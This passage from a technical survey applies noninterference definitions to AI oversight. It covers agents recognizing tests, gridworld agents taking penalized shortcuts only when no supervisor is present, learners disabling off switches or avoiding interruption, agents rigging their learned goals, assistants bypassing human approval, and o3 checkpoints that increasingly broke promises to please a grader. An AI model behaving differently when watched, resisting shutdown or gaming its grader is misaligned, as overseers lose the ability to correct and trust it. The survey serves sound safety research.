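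To measure how an agent's reports influence its operators, a tester could let the agent work normally and then randomly give the operators either the agent's report or a full record of the run. If the operators stopped 2% of runs in one group and 30% in the other, about 23 runs per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

### When agents can recognize a test

All these tests assume that an agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. This is itself a noninterference condition, with the fact that a run is a test as the source and the agent's behavior as the sink:

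P(behavior | test) = P(behavior | real use).

One way to guarantee that an agent behaves the same in tests as in real use is to make the two indistinguishable to it. If its inputs have the same distribution in both, so does its behavior. More generally, the total variation distance between the distributions of its behavior in tests and in real use is at most the distance between the distributions of its inputs, provided that nothing else about the agent changes.

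Biyani and colleagues measured how recognizable their tests were by having two other language models estimate the probability that a transcript came from an evaluation.

| Transcripts | Average score before the stop request | Average score with the stop request |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug fixes | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Developer conversations | 0.430 | 0.788 |

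Inserting a stop request made the developer conversations look much more like tests. But the judges also gave real transcripts from a separate collection an average score of 0.807, so a score of 0.788 doesn't clearly mark a conversation as a test. The two benchmarks were much easier to recognize as tests.

In that separate collection, a cutoff of 0.95 correctly identified 90.0% of the evaluations and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the real transcripts, so the total variation distance between the two groups is at least about 0.82. An agent that recognized tests as well as the judges could behave very differently in the two settings.

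These scores show that an agent could recognize many tests, but not that the seven agents did so or changed their behavior as a result. Biyani and colleagues cite earlier work in which models behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. In their own results, the overall failure rate for developer conversations lies between the rates for the two more recognizable sources, so failure rates show no clear relationship to recognizability. This comparison is weak evidence either way because the three sources also used different interfaces and scoring rules.

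### Never, and not within a fixed number of steps

A complete description of an agent isn't always enough to predict whether it will misbehave. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent could ever violate a set of shutdown conditions, which include stopping when asked and not interfering with the off switch. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and misbehaves if and only if P finishes, so predicting whether the agent ever misbehaves is as hard as predicting whether P finishes.

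This result doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. Designers can restrict themselves to programs that follow checkable rules, as with O'Neill and colleagues' type system. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept such restrictions on agents, and proposes checking only a fixed number of steps instead.

If the number of steps is fixed and there are finitely many possible random choices, the question is decidable, because a checker can try every combination. An agent that makes 20 coin tosses requires 1,048,576 runs. But a model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, which is too many to try one by one.

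Nayebi also claims that a randomized algorithm can decide efficiently whether the probability of a violation within the fixed number of steps is exactly zero. But the algorithm in the proof estimates this probability from samples and answers "safe" whenever the estimate is below 1/4. An agent that violated the conditions in one run out of ten would therefore usually pass.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't fully solve this problem. For example, an agent might use coin tosses to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false, and disable its off switch only if the formula is then true. Its probability of a violation is zero exactly when no assignment makes the formula true, and no known algorithm decides this for every formula in polynomial time. An efficient test can instead check whether the violation rate exceeds a chosen level. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about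 300 runs without a violation, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

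## Learned agents and uncertain worlds

A tester who sees three million runs without a violation learns about one version of an agent, working with particular operators on particular tasks. Developers may then train the agent further, and other operators may take over.

### Training settles the open choices

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small games in which an agent learns by trial and error to move around a grid. In one game, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present. A supervisor is present in half the rounds, and the agent can see whether one is there.

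Here the source is the supervisor's presence and the sink is the agent's route. A design that lets the agent take either route in every game satisfies possibilistic noninterference, because both routes are possible with or without a supervisor. Training then determines which route the agent takes, for example with a reward of 46 for the short route, a reward of 42 for the long route and a penalty of 30.

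| Route with supervisor | Route without supervisor | Average reward | Does the route depend on the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 31 | No |
| Long | Long | 42 | No |
| Long | Short | 44 | Yes |
| Short | Long | 29 | Yes |

Training for reward favors the third policy, under which the supervisor's presence determines the route. Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried produced agents that took the short route when the supervisor was absent. The refinement paradox has a systematic cause here, because training tends to create a dependence wherever a dependence earns more reward, whereas an engineer who settles an open choice may create one by accident.

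Language models, by contrast, satisfy the possibilistic definition too easily. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, point out that the usual way of sampling a model's output gives every token a nonzero probability in theory. Any report therefore remains possible after any task, and the trained model passes the possibilistic test for almost any source, however much the probabilities differ. A useful guarantee about a learned agent has to compare the trained policy's probabilities rather than the design's.

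### Learning that ignores interruptions

An overseer's interruptions can also change what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to change its task.

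They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. A rule I(h), between 0 and 1, gives how strongly the history h calls for an interruption, and θ caps the probability of one. With probability θ × I(h), a separate interruption policy picks the next action; otherwise the agent's own policy does. *Safe interruptibility* requires that, for every such rule and every interruption policy, there is some schedule for raising θ toward 1 under which the agent's own policy still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' simpler version, the learned policy has the same expected value whether or not people could interrupt the agent during training.

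Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, has this property. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. When the agent takes action a in state s, gets reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) a little toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum covers every action a′ in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The argument has four steps:

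1. Suppose someone interrupts the agent in s′ and forces an action. The formula uses the best action in s′, so the forced action doesn't affect the update for Q(s, a).
2. The agent then updates the entry for the forced action, using the reward and state that really followed it. This information about the world is accurate.
3. Interruptions therefore change which entries the agent updates and how often, but not the values that the entries approach.
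4. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the whole table approaches the values it would have reached without interruptions. The agent's preferred actions do too.

The fourth step requires θ to rise slowly. If people always interrupted the agent in some state, it could never try the alternatives there.

Sarsa, a similar algorithm, replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent takes next. If people force that action and it earns little, its low value lowers the estimate for Q(s, a), so the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

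In Orseau and Armstrong's example, each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step in a state where nobody interrupts it, for a total value of 1.8. It can also earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, by passing through a state where it loses a reward if interrupted. If people interrupt it there at least half the time, this second plan is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning still learns the second plan, while Sarsa switches to the first. *Safe Sarsa* fixes this by drawing the next action in its update, a′, from the agent's own policy even when an interruption forces a different action.

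Leike and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 with a grid in which one tile on the way to the goal halted the agent half the time. A button off the direct path disabled these interruptions. An agent trained with the A2C algorithm learned to press the button, while one trained with Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicted. But the researchers first had to change how Rainbow recorded interruptions. When an interruption replaced "left" with "up", Rainbow had to update its estimate for "up". Updating the estimate for "left" would have taught it that moving left often fails, as if the interruption were part of the environment.

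As in the case with several learners, the condition doesn't stop the agent from interfering with interruptions. A Q-learning agent could still press the button if it lay on the agent's shortest path. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, which developers often use to train language models, can easily satisfy the condition.

### The learning target matters

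Researchers first explained these differences by whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, refuted this explanation with Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same change as Safe Sarsa and learns about its own policy but still ignores interruptions. Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the quantity it is designed to estimate or maximize.

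The demonstration uses an agent that chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the simulated task earns 0, and exploiting a flaw in its scoring earns 1. In the real task, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The environment reverses the agent's first choice 10% of the time. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs, and the average rewards follow from these numbers.

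| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real task | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies search for the policy with the highest reward, so they can exploit any connection between the policy and the supervisor's decision. The resulting agent behaves well in simulation and cheats in reality, which gets it more reward than the 1.8 an honest agent would get. Q-learning gets the least reward because its policy doesn't adapt to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call this outcome arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see that the scoring has a flaw.

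However, an algorithm that doesn't learn from changes to its actions also can't learn to avoid damaging itself, unless the designer treats damage as part of the world and only interruptions as changes to the agent's actions. In another grid, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal, which earns a little reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

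### When the agent can influence its own goal

Some agents learn from people what their goal should be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who can ask either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. The goal of becoming a banker yields a reward of 10, and the goal of becoming a doctor yields 1.

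A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function that the agent ends up with is the same under every policy, whatever the agent has seen so far. It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the probability of each reward function being the right one, so that the agent's actions change only what it finds out. In symbols, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each world μ such that, after any complete history h,

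P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum covers all the worlds that the agent considers possible.

| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be either | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
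| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

The probabilities in the first two rows are identical, so probabilistic noninterference from the child's choice to the learned goal can't tell them apart. To see why the second process is influenceable, consider the world in which the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor":

1. If the mother answers "banker", the child becomes certain that banker is the right goal. This world is still possible, so banker must be the right goal in it.
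2. If the father answers "doctor", the child becomes certain that doctor is the right goal. This world is still possible, so doctor must be the right goal in it.

No single assignment of goals to worlds can satisfy both.

Unriggability is weaker still, because it fixes only the average reward function. One action could give the agent the average of two reward functions for certain, while another gave it each of the two with probability 1/2. The process would be unriggable even though the two actions lead to different distributions over reward functions.

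Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this weakness matters. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and the agent should then try to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Whether or not it does this, it has a 1/2 chance of being rewarded if White wins, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward.

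They also trained agents by Q-learning on a grid where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor and each step subtracts 0.1. The mother's answer counted as the correct goal. A *counterfactual* agent's goal was whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whether or not it went.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
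|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the standard agent can predict the answer and avoids hearing it. An agent that learns its limits from an operator could likewise avoid asking about an action the operator would forbid.

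The counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but someone has to choose the default policy in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting an agent's goal can't simply require the learning process to be fully independent of the agent's behavior, because that behavior can affect their corrections.

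### Requiring the bound for a whole set of models

Even with a fixed agent, a designer may not know the operator's probabilities. One response is to choose a set of models and require the same tolerance in all of them. For every model P in the set, every sink strategy t and any two source strategies s and s′, the condition is

TV(P(· | s, t), P(· | s′, t)) ≤ ε,

where TV is the total variation distance between the sink's views. With one model in the set, this is approximate noninterference, while a set with every possible model would again guarantee no tolerance below 1. A useful set lies somewhere in between.

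Suppose some operators rely on the agent's report and stop the run with probability 0.30 after a full report and 0.02 after a selective one. The other operators read an independent log and stop the run with probability 0.30 regardless of the report.

| Operators who rely on the report | Stop after a full report | Stop after a selective report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.272 | 0.028 |
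| 50% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

A system tested with the first group stays within a tolerance of 0.05, but exceeds it if staff changes produce the second group. The gap is 0.28 times the share of operators who rely on the report, so the guarantee holds for every mixture in which that share is at most about 18%. A mixture of models never has a larger gap than the worst model in it, so the designer needs to check only the extreme cases.

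A wrong causal graph is harder to guard against. Suppose all operators read only the log and stop 30% of the runs they review. The designer's graph has no path from the report to the decision, so the gap is zero for any probabilities assigned to the graph. But the designer overlooked a filter that reads the agent's report and sends for review every run with a full report but only one in 15 of those with a selective report. The probability of a stop is then 0.30 after a full report and 0.02 after a selective one. Wider ranges of probabilities would not have revealed this gap, because the set did not include a model with a path from the report to the decision.

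The designer also has to decide which uncertain quantities vary together. An operator's stop rate might lie anywhere between 10% and 40%. If the rate is always the same after either report, every model in the set has a gap of zero, but if it can differ between reports, the gap can be as large as 0.30.

### Small changes to the world

An agent trained in one world can fail in a nearly identical one. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, with 50 points for reaching the goal, and then moved the bridge by one square. In the changed world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C averaged −78.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

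Gunter and colleagues looked for conditions under which an agent that doesn't resist shutdown still won't resist it after a small change. They measure how similar two worlds are by their rewards and by what can happen next in each state. Suppose every policy within some margin of the best one shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar world, every policy that is within half that margin and doesn't "play dead" shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps.

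An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but can be left. An arbitrarily small change to the tested world can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. A set of models that includes every world within a small distance of the tested one can therefore include one in which the agent avoids shutdown.

The theorem also allows temporary resistance. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could improperly influence the decision to shut it down and still satisfy their definition, as long as it shuts down later.

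### Deferring with private information

Uncertainty can also give an agent a reason to let people decide. In the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, an assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or refuse the action. The assistant and the person share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because a rational person allows the action only if it is worth 10.

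This argument assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

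| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages 2, for an overall average of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, while the person decides as before. Legacy code then averages 1 and modern code 2.5, for an overall average of 1.75.

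The assistant therefore bypasses the person in half of all cases, even though both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational. With legacy code on version 1.0, the person would have refused if asked, so the assistant's choice lowers the probability of a refusal from 1 to 0. This violates both the possibilistic and probabilistic definitions.

An accurate report would remove the assistant's reason for bypassing the person. If the assistant always said which kind of code it had written and then waited, the person could refuse both harmful combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss.

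Partial improvements are less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that the assistant may wait less often when the person gets more information, the assistant gets less, or the assistant can send longer but still limited messages. More information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a designer can't assume it makes the assistant more willing to wait.

Human error also weakens the case for waiting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the assistant will remain under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person judges it correctly 90% of the time. Waiting is worth 10p − 1 and acting at once is worth 20p − 10, so waiting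 is better than acting only if p is below 0.9, the person's accuracy. If training raises the assistant's confidence above that threshold, it can stop deferring even when its confidence is mistaken.

### Training for neutrality

Cullen and colleagues tried to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. They reward an agent less when it keeps choosing the same length. In a simplified version, an agent plays ten games, each short or long. Its reward for doing as well as possible at the length it chose is 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier game of that length. The total reward is about 6.5 for ten long games and about 8.2 for five of each, so the agent does best by mixing the lengths. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, agents trained with this kind of reward come close to optimal in gridworlds.

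The result shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choices in a small world. The agent's choices can still affect shutdown, as they do in the coin-collecting game.

An agent may mix the lengths because it has no preference between them, or because it has learned that mixing earns more reward. The two agents look the same in training, but the second might stop mixing if it inferred that the scoring had changed.

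### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for the second kind of agent. The researchers changed what a language model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, and measured how its behavior changed. Here the belief about the grader is the source and the behavior is the sink.

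The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. These implied that the grader rewards one behavior and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each behavior occurred.

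Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might have recognized the prompt as a test. The second authority is there because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted assumed the others wanted it too.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. Each percentage below comes from about 300 runs.

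| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The influence of the swapped beliefs, measured as total variation distance, grew from 0.16 to 0.78. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

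The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, with 36 trained copies at each stage and 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented EU law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks, but smaller and mixed on others. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

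To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy was trained to please, but the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat for reward. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

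A large difference is good evidence that a model's behavior depends on these beliefs and that it follows the grader when the two authorities conflict. A difference of zero would not show that its behavior is independent of the beliefs. Each pair of copies differs in what both authorities want, so if a model gave them equal weight, the effects of the two beliefs would cancel, even if each was strong on its own.

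The o3 results show that independence from the grader can weaken during training, at least without safety training. They also show that a single test can mislead, because the late model broke 9% of its promises when it associated the grader with honesty and 87% when it held the opposite belief. A guarantee for such an agent has to cover every belief about its grader that it might plausibly acquire.
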